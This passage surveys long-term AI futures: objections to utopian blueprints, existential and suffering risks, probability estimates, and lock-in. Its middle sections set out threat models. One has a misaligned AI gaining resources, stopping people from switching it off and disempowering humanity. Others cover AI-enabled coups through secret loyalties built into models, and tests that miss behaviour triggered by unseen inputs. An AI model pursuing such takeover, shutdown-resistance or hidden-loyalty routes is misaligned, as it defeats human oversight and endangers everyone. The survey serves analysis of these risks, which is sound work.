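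The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a long reflection would be a terrible idea, because only something like a world government could stop everyone from competing and expanding for so long, and such a government might never give up its power. This objection is strong against a reflection that bans most change but weaker against one that forbids only a short list of actions, though somebody would still have to enforce the list. The people reflecting could also reach the wrong conclusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that the first generation able to make its values permanent might do so without thinking hard about them. The superintelligent advisers in *AI 2040* would be a safeguard only if they were good at philosophy.

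### Objections to blueprints

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper objected to rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint. He argued that this takes a long time and needs strong central power. Because almost every change will hurt someone, the rulers have to ignore or suppress complaints, so they can't find out whether the plan is working. If they change many things at once, they also can't tell which change caused which result. Popper preferred reforms aimed at particular evils, such as disease or unemployment, because people agree about these more readily and can reverse a reform that fails.

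Isaiah Berlin thought a perfect society was impossible even in theory, because real values, such as liberty and equality or justice and mercy, can conflict. No society could have all of them in full. He also feared that people who believed in a perfect society would think no sacrifice too great to reach it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill can answer part of Berlin's objection, because the best feasible future can involve compromises between values. But his fear applies directly to anyone who would risk extinction to turn a good future into the best one. Popper's advice suits Amodei's medical hopes well, since malaria is a specific evil and doctors can withdraw a bad drug. It is harder to follow when a society has only one chance to decide, as it might when the first settlers divide up other star systems. In that case, Popper's reasoning supports delay, but a delay that required a powerful world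 authority would bring back the danger he feared most.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick offered another way to avoid a blueprint. He argued that people differ too much for any single community to be best for everyone. He proposed a framework in which people could found whatever communities they liked, from monasteries to communes to free-market towns, as long as nobody had to join and everyone could leave. A minimal state would protect these rights. People would learn by trying different communities, and the bad ones would lose their members.

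Critics reply that the framework works well only for people who can really leave. Children don't choose where they grow up, and adults may lack the money to move or not know of anywhere better. Nozick recognised that children were a difficult case. Digital minds would be harder, because a community could design minds that never wanted to leave, or own minds that had no legal right to leave. Neighbouring communities that considered this slavery would not accept it as a local custom.

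Nozick's framework would therefore need a common rule about which beings have the right to leave, and another about how much land, energy or space each community may claim. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that, on some moral views, any division of space would be catastrophic, even an equal one, since many people might waste their share or use it to do harm. Communities that disagreed about religion or family life could still live side by side, but they would have to agree on both rules before anyone could choose where to live.

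## The worst outcomes

The worst outcomes of advanced AI would permanently end either humanity's existence or its say over its future. Philosophers call such an outcome an existential catastrophe, an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Communities that divide up land or space badly, by contrast, can renegotiate later as long as people survive and still have some say.

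### Three forms of existential catastrophe

For Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, losing our potential means getting stuck in a bad set of futures. He distinguishes three forms:

- **Extinction.** No humans are left.
- **Unrecoverable collapse.** People survive, but civilisation doesn't, and nobody can rebuild it. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gives the example of a disaster that also ruins the environment.
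- **Unrecoverable dystopia.** Civilisation survives in a terrible form, with little or no value, and cannot escape it.

Ord also sorts dystopias by who wants them. In one kind, nobody does, but people can't coordinate to change things. In another, a small group forces its preferred world on everyone else. In the third, most people want the world they have because they are badly mistaken about what is valuable.

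A disaster can kill billions of people without being existential. If a war killed 90 percent of humanity, about 800 million people would remain, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century, and their descendants might rebuild. A permanent dystopia would be existential even if it killed nobody. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably fear the war more.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys four broad approaches to defining the term, the first of which counts only extinction. One of the harder choices is between defining it as a loss of potential and defining it as a loss of expected value. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of a very good future, and the collapse of a treaty cuts this to 20 percent. The good future is still possible, so humanity has kept its potential, but it has lost three quarters of its chance of reaching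 it. The choice of definition matters most for a slow decline, in which no single event makes a good future impossible.

### Suffering on a vast scale

Some people think a future could be worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They describe three types of outcome:

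- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population suffers terribly, and the population is so large that this exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy lives are still in the majority after counting everyone who will ever live.

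For example, if one in a million minds suffered terribly in a civilisation of 100 billion billion, there would be 100 trillion victims, nearly a thousand times the number of humans who have ever lived. Yet almost everyone might be happy. A classical utilitarian might accept this if so many good lives could not exist without it, but would reject a pan-generational net suffering outcome, in which total suffering exceeds total happiness across all generations. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would rather the civilisation had never existed.

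Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients to support the idea that some fates are worse than death. Most of the patients said that being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than dying. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that the patients may not have experienced the conditions they were judging, but add that some people in bad health choose euthanasia where it is legal. This is good evidence that individuals can regard a life as worse than none, but it doesn't show how to weigh a few terrible lives against many good ones.

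The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides the causes of s-risks into side effects of large projects, deliberate harm, and natural processes. A company might run billions of digital workers without realising they are in distress, a dictator might torture digital copies of his enemies, or settlers might fill other planets with wild animals that starve. The first two examples assume that digital minds can suffer.

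People who disagree about whether vast suffering is worse than extinction can still cooperate. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other.

### Takeover by misaligned AI

Researchers describe several routes to these outcomes. The best known is a takeover by misaligned AI, which might happen as follows:

1. Companies build AI that is better than people at research, planning and persuasion.
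2. Training gives it goals that its developers did not intend.
3. The developers fail to notice, or they notice and carry on because a rival is close behind.
4. The AI gains enough money, computers or machinery to act against people.
5. It kills or permanently disempowers them, perhaps only because they are in its way.

The race ending of *AI 2027* follows this pattern. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre explains why the second step is plausible. He points out that AI systems learn to achieve goals without anyone telling them how, and that they consist mostly of numbers that researchers can barely interpret. He expects superhuman AI to have every incentive to improve itself, and doubts that people could control something they can neither understand nor predict.

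*Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, an article in the Hungarian publication Qubit, reports informal evidence about the third step. Daniel Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people, some 40 percent of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it had fully automated its AI research. The typical answer was three months, and they expected the company to give up only a third of that lead for safety. A show of hands is weak evidence, but many of these people have inside knowledge of the companies.

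The fourth step is probably the easiest to doubt. An AI with the wrong goals might be clumsy, or other systems might be watching it, and a failed attempt would alert everyone. Aguirre's point about prediction isn't enough to establish this step, because people can't predict a chess program's moves either, but they can still turn it off. His argument also requires that a superintelligence would find a way to stop people from turning it off. That is plausible if it is far more capable than everything guarding it, but much less so if it is only slightly more capable.

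### Seizure of power by a small group

In another route, the AI is aligned, but with people who want to take over a country. According to Qubit, members of the AI Futures Project warn that a handful of people, or even one person, could end up controlling the world's only army of superintelligences.

A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove that need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Whoever controlled these systems would then use them to take over the government and put down any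 resistance.

This route depends on a small group gaining exclusive control before anyone stops it. If several companies have similar systems, or if the army tests whom its machines obey before arming them, the plan will probably fail. Secret loyalties are the most worrying version, because inspectors may not know how to find them. How long the new rulers could stay in power is a separate question, about lock-in.

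### War and misuse

Aguirre also fears that AI will let more people create weapons of mass destruction, outside the social and legal systems that hold people accountable. War between states is possible even without such misuse. He expects major powers to act if they believe an adversary is about to gain a decisive advantage, much as losing teams did in Intelligence Rising.

Such a disaster could begin when a terrorist group gets an AI system to design a virus, or when one country bombs another's data centres and the war turns nuclear. The start is fairly easy to imagine, but it is much harder to explain why nobody would survive, or why the survivors could never recover. A virus would have to reach remote islands and people already in isolation. A war would have to leave conditions in which even a few hundred million people could not rebuild. These disasters are therefore more likely to kill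 enormous numbers of people than to cause extinction or permanent collapse, though a war could also be existential if it left the winner in permanent control.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over their economies, governments and cultures without a coup, a rebellious AI or a sudden leap in capability. These systems serve people fairly well, they say, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work, so they can't neglect people too badly. If AI did the work, this protection would disappear, and much of the deliberate steering would stop working too, because a strike, for example, achieves little when a machine can do the job.

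In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. People can buy coffee because others are paid to grow, ship and brew it, and they can afford it mostly because they have jobs themselves. AI could end this mutual dependence by replacing workers. It can work day and night, a company can copy it for the cost of the computing power, and employers pay no social security contributions for it. A company that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than its rivals. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills that AI is expected to replace, which would make people even less competitive. In one simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so good pay in the early years would be weak evidence that wages will stay high.

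Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence. Someone whose income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold would have a fiftieth of their former share. In the absolute kind, people can't meet their basic needs. Suppose a household earns 100 and spends 30 of it on food, energy and housing. Its income doubles to 200, but AI companies bid up land and energy prices until the same necessities cost 300. The household can no longer afford them, even though the economy looks extremely successful.

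*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which capable AI is widely adopted and people lose their jobs and cannot afford to survive. Owning shares in AI companies might protect some people, but perhaps not for long. Kulveit's team mentions the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats did not starve, so their example supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

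Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue instead tend to be less accountable, and one that lived on taxes from AI companies might go the same way. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, while automated forces might not refuse, and AI surveillance could detect a protest before it started. Laws might become so complex that even ministers needed AI to explain them. Elections could continue throughout, but they would have less and less effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that this decline isn't inevitable, although Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

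Culture is the least obvious part of the argument. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out too. AI can write, recommend and respond to cultural works, so it could keep ideas alive even if they do people no good. It can also test messages to find which ones exploit human weaknesses, and do so far faster than societies can learn to resist them.

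Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its conversations, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from another company, would then adopt a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. The example shows a pattern spreading partly because machines reproduce it easily, though Sydney did little harm and one persona is weak evidence for a claim about all of culture.

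Kulveit's team doubts that even a healthy government could rescue people from an economy that no longer needs them. If it taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed them, and they would have little to bargain with if it cut the payments. A government that regulated AI content to protect its citizens would gain power over what they believe. Giving voters more direct control would make the government more vulnerable to whatever was shaping their opinions. Meanwhile, AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and publicity to win weaker regulation, which would increase their profits further.

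Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems is not enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, taxing AI revenue, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since countries that adopt them may fall behind, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

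The argument seems weakest for the middle period, when AI has taken many jobs but people still have most of the votes, property and weapons. They would have strong reasons to object and the means to act on them.

### Resistance and other missing mechanisms

In August 2026, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences made this objection at length. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios extend current trends and treat society as a passive recipient of technology. Their feedback loops make the danger worse but never hold it back. He criticises Kulveit's team and also Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes many smaller harms from AI building up until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Jedlička names several social mechanisms that could redirect events:

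- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe is happening. A rumour can ruin a sound bank, and layoffs that people blame on AI can cause unrest even if bad management was the real reason.
- **Mobilisation and countermobilisation.** Those who lose from AI may organise against it, while those whose livelihoods depend on it organise in its defence.
- **Path dependence.** Early decisions, such as whether companies release their models openly, constrain later ones.
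- **Differences between countries.** The European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions that AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and with different effects.
- **Attachment and reactance.** Some people will bond with AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that AI threatens their freedom and will fight to get it back.

Jedlička expects these mechanisms to produce many branching futures. He also coins the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superintelligence. This break could happen before superintelligence arrives and might even prevent it.

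He is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely, but his examples of resistance are not encouraging enough to support his argument. The Luddites smashed textile machinery in 1811–12, but mechanisation continued. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI, but they had bargaining power because the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will lose this kind of power, so resistance will probably work much better if it comes early. Attachment could even speed up disempowerment, because people who love their AI companions may vote against restricting them.

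Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that a government that crushed the unrest might settle its society's path permanently. He offers his mechanisms as additions to the range of scenarios, without saying how likely each is. Kulveit's team could accept most of them and still argue that competition pushes the branches toward a similar end. To test that argument, scenario writers would have to describe what happens to a country that limits AI while its neighbours don't.

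### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with the view of AI that most of these routes rely on. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because companies have to reorganise their work around it and fields such as medicine are slow to adopt anything that could kill people. They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. People decide how much power to give it, they argue, and can use audits, monitoring and fail-safes to contain a system that isn't perfectly aligned. They expect much of people's work to become supervising AI. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few developers because that would concentrate power and make society less resilient.

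In a September 2025 follow-up, they stressed that "normal" does not mean unimportant or predictable. That November, they and members of the AI Futures Project published a statement of common ground, agreeing that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within the next few years. The two groups therefore disagree largely about whether that will happen.

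Slow adoption would give people more time to notice a misaligned system or an attempted coup. Rapid gains on tests don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument is mainly about how quickly people adopt AI, although the rapid adoption of coding agents in early 2026 is some evidence against them in one industry. Their view is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, because that could happen through decades of ordinary adoption. They expect companies to keep people in charge because badly controlled AI is bad for business, while Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with close human oversight to lose to those without it.

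### Estimates of the probability

Researchers have published very different probabilities of disaster. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports Ord's rough estimate for all existential risks together, and his book gives a separate figure for AI. A 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. The 2023 survey of AI researchers also covered extinction. More recent figures come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote; and the AI Futures Project.

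| Source | Date | What the estimate is about | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause within 100 years | 1 in 6 |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within 100 years | 1 in 10 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
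| AI researchers | 2023 | AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% (median) |
| Critch | 2024 | Extinction after humanity gradually cedes control to AGI | 50% |
| Hinton | 2024 | Human extinction caused by AI within 30 years | 10–20% |
| AI Futures Project members, according to Qubit | 2026 | Literal human extinction caused by misaligned AI | 10–30% |

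Critch puts most of his 50 percent between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. His figure is more than 100 times the superforecasters'. Qubit notes that the AI Futures Project's range is not extreme among AI safety researchers, but that scientists as a whole are far from consensus. The tournament and the survey both predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so the participants may have changed their minds since.

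Averaging these numbers would be a mistake. A permanent dystopia would count for Ord but not for Hinton, and the estimates cover different periods. They may also depend on different assumptions about what governments will do. Kokotajlo's 15 percent, for example, is conditional on the world following Plan A, so it can't be compared with a figure for an uncontrolled race.

Wording affects estimates even within one survey. The researchers who were asked only about losing control of AI gave a median of 10 percent, twice the median for the broader question, which includes that danger. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern when they asked different people a narrow and a broad question about diplomatic relations.

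The answer can also depend on which average is used. For the survey's broader question, the median was 5 percent but the mean was about 16 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. If one person says 0.1 percent and another says 50 percent, the ordinary average is about 25 percent and the geometric mean is about 2 percent. We can't tell from either average which person has the better argument. Surveying more people helps less than it seems to, because many have read the same books and talked to each other. People who already fear AI are also more likely to become AI safety researchers.

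Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no well-tested theory to calculate from. This is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 5 and 10 percent, but a weaker reason to ignore the risk, since even a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

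Forecasters could make their disagreements more useful by breaking each route into steps, as the decision tree in *The Economics of p(doom)* does. Suppose two people both think that misaligned superintelligence has a 60 percent chance of arriving. One thinks it would then have an 80 percent chance of killing everyone, and the other says 2 percent. Their overall estimates are 48 percent and 1.2 percent, and they differ only because the two people disagree about whether humans could contain such a system. They could then look for evidence on that question, for example by testing whether weaker AI systems can reliably catch stronger ones that researchers have trained to deceive them.

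## Lock-in and irreversibility

Ord's three forms of existential catastrophe are all permanent by definition. Anyone who claims that an outcome would be an existential catastrophe therefore has to show that nobody could undo it later, which can be harder than showing that it would be terrible. Most long-lasting things are not permanent, and they last for different reasons.

### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

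Persistence only means that something continues. People have baked bread for thousands of years because they like it, but they could stop. Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events. A change is irreversible if undoing it is impossible or prohibitively difficult. Lock-in makes a feature of society very hard to change for a very long time.

Human extinction is the clearest case of irreversibility because humans would not return, though it may not end civilisation permanently. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually.

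A constitution that is hard to amend locks in its rules to a moderate degree. In the United States, 38 of the 50 states have to approve an amendment, so 13 can block one. But Americans wrote a ban on alcohol into their constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933.

The QWERTY keyboard layout is path dependent. It dates from the typewriters of the 1870s, and a different early history might have left us with another layout. Anyone can switch layouts by changing a computer setting, but getting everybody to switch would be very difficult.

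An irreversible act does not necessarily lock anything in. For example, once thousands of people have downloaded a model's published weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, no company or government can get every copy back. But most users move on when a better model appears, and after a few years the release may hardly matter, unless somebody has used the model to do lasting harm.

### Degrees of reversibility

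How reversible a change is depends on how hard it would be to undo, who could undo it, and how long its effects would last if no one did.

| Change | What reversal would take | Who could do it | How long the effects may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nothing would work | Nobody | Forever |
| A rule in a hard-to-amend constitution | Agreement among a large majority | Legislators and voters acting together | Decades or centuries |
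| The QWERTY standard | Retraining nearly everyone who types | Individuals for themselves, but no one for society | As long as people type |
| Publication of model weights | Finding and deleting every copy | Practically nobody | A few years, or longer if someone misuses the model |

Whether a lock-in can be reversed can change over time. Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes Britain's small coal wagons, which were already out of date by the early twentieth century. By one estimate, larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But the mines owned many of the old wagons, the law required the railways to carry them or pay high compensation, and the savings would come only after most of them were gone, so no railway could profitably act alone. After the Second World War the state nationalised both the railways and the mines, and the small wagons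 soon disappeared.

Delay can also make reversal more expensive. North America had six common railway gauges (distances between the rails) by the 1870s, but its railways agreed on one fairly soon after long-distance traffic grew. Spain kept a gauge different from France's, and by the time its economy had joined the rest of Europe's, converting the tracks would have cost about $5 billion. Reversal also doesn't undo earlier harm, such as the deaths caused by a dictatorship that falls after fifty years.

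Lock-in is hard to define when only some people could reverse a situation. Ord describes lock-in as a situation in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Suppose a dictator could abolish torture with one order but never will. The change is possible, but the victims cannot bring it about. We could instead define lock-in as a situation that is hard to change for those who want to change it, but that definition fails if the dictator has designed citizens who want nothing different.

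In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023; first circulated in 2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call a feature of the future locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty about it before that moment and much less afterwards. In an interview quoted in *What is lock-in*, Finnveden gave a simpler definition, in which a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The longer definition is better because the simpler one also covers mere persistence, such as people's need to eat. But the three authors admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision that nobody can revisit from a careful one that people remain free to change but almost certainly won't.

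### The argument over QWERTY

The term "lock-in" owes much of its popularity to a dispute among economists about whether history can leave a society with something worse than it could have had. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that it can. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. Rival machines soon solved the jamming in other ways, and in the early 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Then touch typing arrived, and its teachers taught it on QWERTY. David identified three features of the business that turned this small lead into a lasting one:

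- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typist's skill is useful only on a matching machine.
- **Economies of scale.** The more offices had QWERTY machines, the more it paid to learn QWERTY, and the more trained typists there were, the more it paid an office to buy one.
- **Quasi-irreversible investment.** A factory could cheaply rearrange the keys, but a typist could not cheaply relearn them.

By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

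The economist W. Brian Arthur described a general model of this process in a 1989 paper that, according to SFI Press, drew attention to how common such positive feedback is. In one version, technique A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technique B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. After 90 adoptions each, A would be worth 19 and B 31. But each newcomer compares what the two are worth at the time, so everyone chooses A, and B never gets the users who would have made it better.

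Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that people can foresee this. If somebody owns technique B, they can sell it at a loss to early users and make the money back later. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) also disputed the QWERTY example, finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for such dramatic gains was dubious, and cited studies that found an advantage of only 2 to 6 percent for Dvorak, too little to justify retraining.

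In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David answered that the critics had misunderstood what path dependence implies for policy. He also suggested, mischievously, that economists resisted the idea because they had already put so much into their existing theories.

Puffert's verdict seems fair to both sides. QWERTY is probably somewhat worse than the alternatives, perhaps by 10 percent, according to the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, and its early history plausibly explains why we have it. But switching would not bring anyone an easy gain. The evidence on how QWERTY first became the standard is still limited, since Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's point about who taught typing.

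Liebowitz and Margolis later argued that an outcome counts as a real failure only if someone could have corrected it for less than the benefit of doing so. This test is sensible for a government considering whether to intervene in the typewriter market, but it is poor for judging long-run outcomes, because a dictatorship too strong to overthrow would not count as a failure.

People can also stick with an old system when everyone would gain from switching. Suppose switching keyboards costs each typist $1,000, and is worth $2,000 to her if everybody switches but only $500 if she switches alone. No typist has a reason to go first. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* uses game theory to describe staying with the old keyboard as an inefficient equilibrium. A law or a large buyer could solve this problem, because nobody is defending QWERTY. But in a society locked in by force, anyone who tries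 to organise a change faces an opponent.

### A model with two permanent endings

Mathematicians call a state absorbing if nothing that enters it ever leaves. In an example with invented numbers, a society that is not yet locked in has a 0.2 percent chance each year of entering a good absorbing state and a 0.3 percent chance of entering a bad one.

Of 1,000 such societies, about two settle well in the first year, three settle badly, and 995 remain open. Each year after that, the same proportions of the societies still open settle well and badly. In the long run, two settle well for every three that settle badly, so the chance of a good ending is 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 40 percent. The share still open after *n* years is 0.995 to the power *n*, which falls to half after about 139 years.

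| Change to the model | Chance of a good ending | Years until half have settled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 139 |
| Bad rate halved | 57% | 198 |
| Good rate doubled | 57% | 99 |
| Both rates halved | 40% | 277 |

Halving the danger and doubling the opportunity improve the odds equally. Slowing everything down gives people about 138 more years before half the societies have settled, but it makes a good ending more likely only if people use that time to change the ratio between the rates.

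Under the model's assumptions, the rates are constant and don't depend on the past, and there are only two kinds of ending, both permanent. If both rates instead fell steadily, halving every century, about 49 percent of societies would never settle. This matters because Finnveden and colleagues use the constant-rate version as a reason to expect that societies will stabilise eventually.

The assumption about exits matters even more. Suppose societies leave the bad state at a rate of 0.01 percent a year and become open again, while the good state remains permanent. Every society then eventually reaches the good state, but spends an average of 15,000 years in the bad one first. If societies also leave the good state at that rate, they keep moving between states. At any distant date, about 39 percent are in the good state, 59 percent in the bad one and 2 percent open, regardless of where they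 started.

### Storing a goal exactly

Every past regime has leaked. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could bring the leak close to zero. Their claim is about what would be possible, and they leave it mostly open whether anyone would do it. The argument has three premises:

1. AI makes it possible to store detailed goals for millions of years without losing any information.
2. An institution run by AI can pursue those goals faithfully and check that its own systems still share them.
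3. If such an institution starts out with overwhelming power, nothing on Earth need stop it.

Writing preserves words but loses most of what the writer thought. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing. An AI that had spent years learning its founders' views could answer new questions as they would have, and its owners could restart the same AI a million years later.

Computers can make copying errors very rare by keeping several copies and following the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of going wrong between checks, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and with five copies about 0.001 percent. Better error-correcting codes make errors even rarer and use less storage. If the copies are on different continents, no single earthquake or fire can destroy them all.

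But a perfectly preserved goal can still be ambiguous. An AI that has to protect democracy forever must decide whether digital minds can vote, and whether someone who makes a thousand copies of himself then gets a thousand votes. Its founders may never have thought about this, or may have disagreed. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting many copies of the original AI, giving each a different summary of the problem, and having them debate it. If they still disagree, a cautious institution could avoid the subject or, in the extreme case, halt philosophy and technological progress so that no new dilemmas arise. That would work for a long time, but an institution without the technology to leave Earth would not survive the planet's destruction.

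### Enforcing the goal

As in a coup, AI enforcers could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an institution's orders, provided that someone can align the AI. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be easier than the alignment problem AI companies face now, because the enforcers would need only human-level ability and small errors in their values might be tolerable. The institution could also ban unaligned systems, so the enforcers wouldn't have to compete with them.

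Even well-aligned systems might change as they learn about the world. An institution could frequently reset them to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise them, and simulate emergencies to see how they behave. For important decisions, it could consult the original version. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what they meant.

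Two of these checks, majority voting and testing, are weaker than they look. A majority vote corrects random errors, but copies of one AI may share a flaw. If there is a 1 percent chance that the same argument misleads every copy, a vote among five copies does not reduce that chance. Testing can miss a system that behaves well except in response to some input its testers cannot produce. For this problem, Finnveden's team can only propose supervising the system whenever such an input turns up, or reading its internal workings directly.

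The enforcers could also become rivals. Suppose one copy of an AI governs Asia and another governs the Americas, each with its own army. After a century of different experience, they disagree about a case, and each concludes that the other has drifted. A single central interpreter would prevent this, but then one failure could corrupt the whole institution. Several interpreters who settle their differences before anybody acts would be safer, as long as they all keep accepting the procedure. Faithful enforcement is the least certain of the three premises, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

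### Keeping out disruption

Natural disasters are a fairly small threat to a locked-in institution. Ord estimates that they pose an existential risk to humanity of about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, an institution as fragile as humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. An AI institution could be much hardier, since asteroids and volcanoes mostly kill by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

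People would be a threat only if they could gather enough force in secret. Finnveden and colleagues note that, at the extreme, one loyal AI could watch each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly equal to that of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the output of the world economy. But computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper every decade, and a hundredfold fall would reduce the annual cost to $7 trillion. The institution probably wouldn't need to watch everyone constantly. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for space.

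Unforeseen conditions are the hardest to rule out because nobody can list them. Finnveden's team names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about control, since a hack could do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in one with many. Alien civilisations might also interfere, though probably not for billions of years. For these reasons, the team is most confident that a stagnant society could last millions of years on Earth. It thinks it more likely than not that such a society could last a trillion years if no aliens turn up.

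### Regimes that claimed permanence

The most natural objection to the lock-in argument is the historical record of regimes and policies that did not last. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted twelve years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

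Finnveden and colleagues reply that AI could remove the causes that brought down past regimes. A world government would have no foreign enemies to intervene, AI leaders wouldn't age or die, a society that had already invented everything would face no new technologies that favoured new values, and aligned AI soldiers wouldn't rebel. Removing just one of these causes might not keep a regime in power much longer. The researcher Anders Sandberg has estimated that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged.

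The reply works against anyone who simply extrapolates from history. A regime that never depends on human soldiers differs from every regime so far, so past failures are weak evidence about whether it would fail. They are better evidence about how far to trust confidence that a regime will last, because rulers who expected their system to last forever had usually dealt with the threats they knew about and fell to something else. The list of four causes comes from past regimes, and a very different regime might fall in a new way. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, which predates the full argument, called lock-in one of the weakest parts of its own case that this century could be the most important in history. The later work fills in much of the detail, but no one has tested any of it.

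### Lock-in without a final plan

MacAskill is answering people who think the effects of what we do now will eventually "wash out", as they do in the model where both states leak, unless they change whether we go extinct. To refute them, he has to show that some effects could easily have gone otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably make the future better or worse. He calls this persistent path dependence and sees no sharp line between it and lock-in. For example, a world led by China and a world led by the United States might both change enormously over the centuries, but it could still matter which of them came first.

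AI enforcement is only one of the routes he describes:

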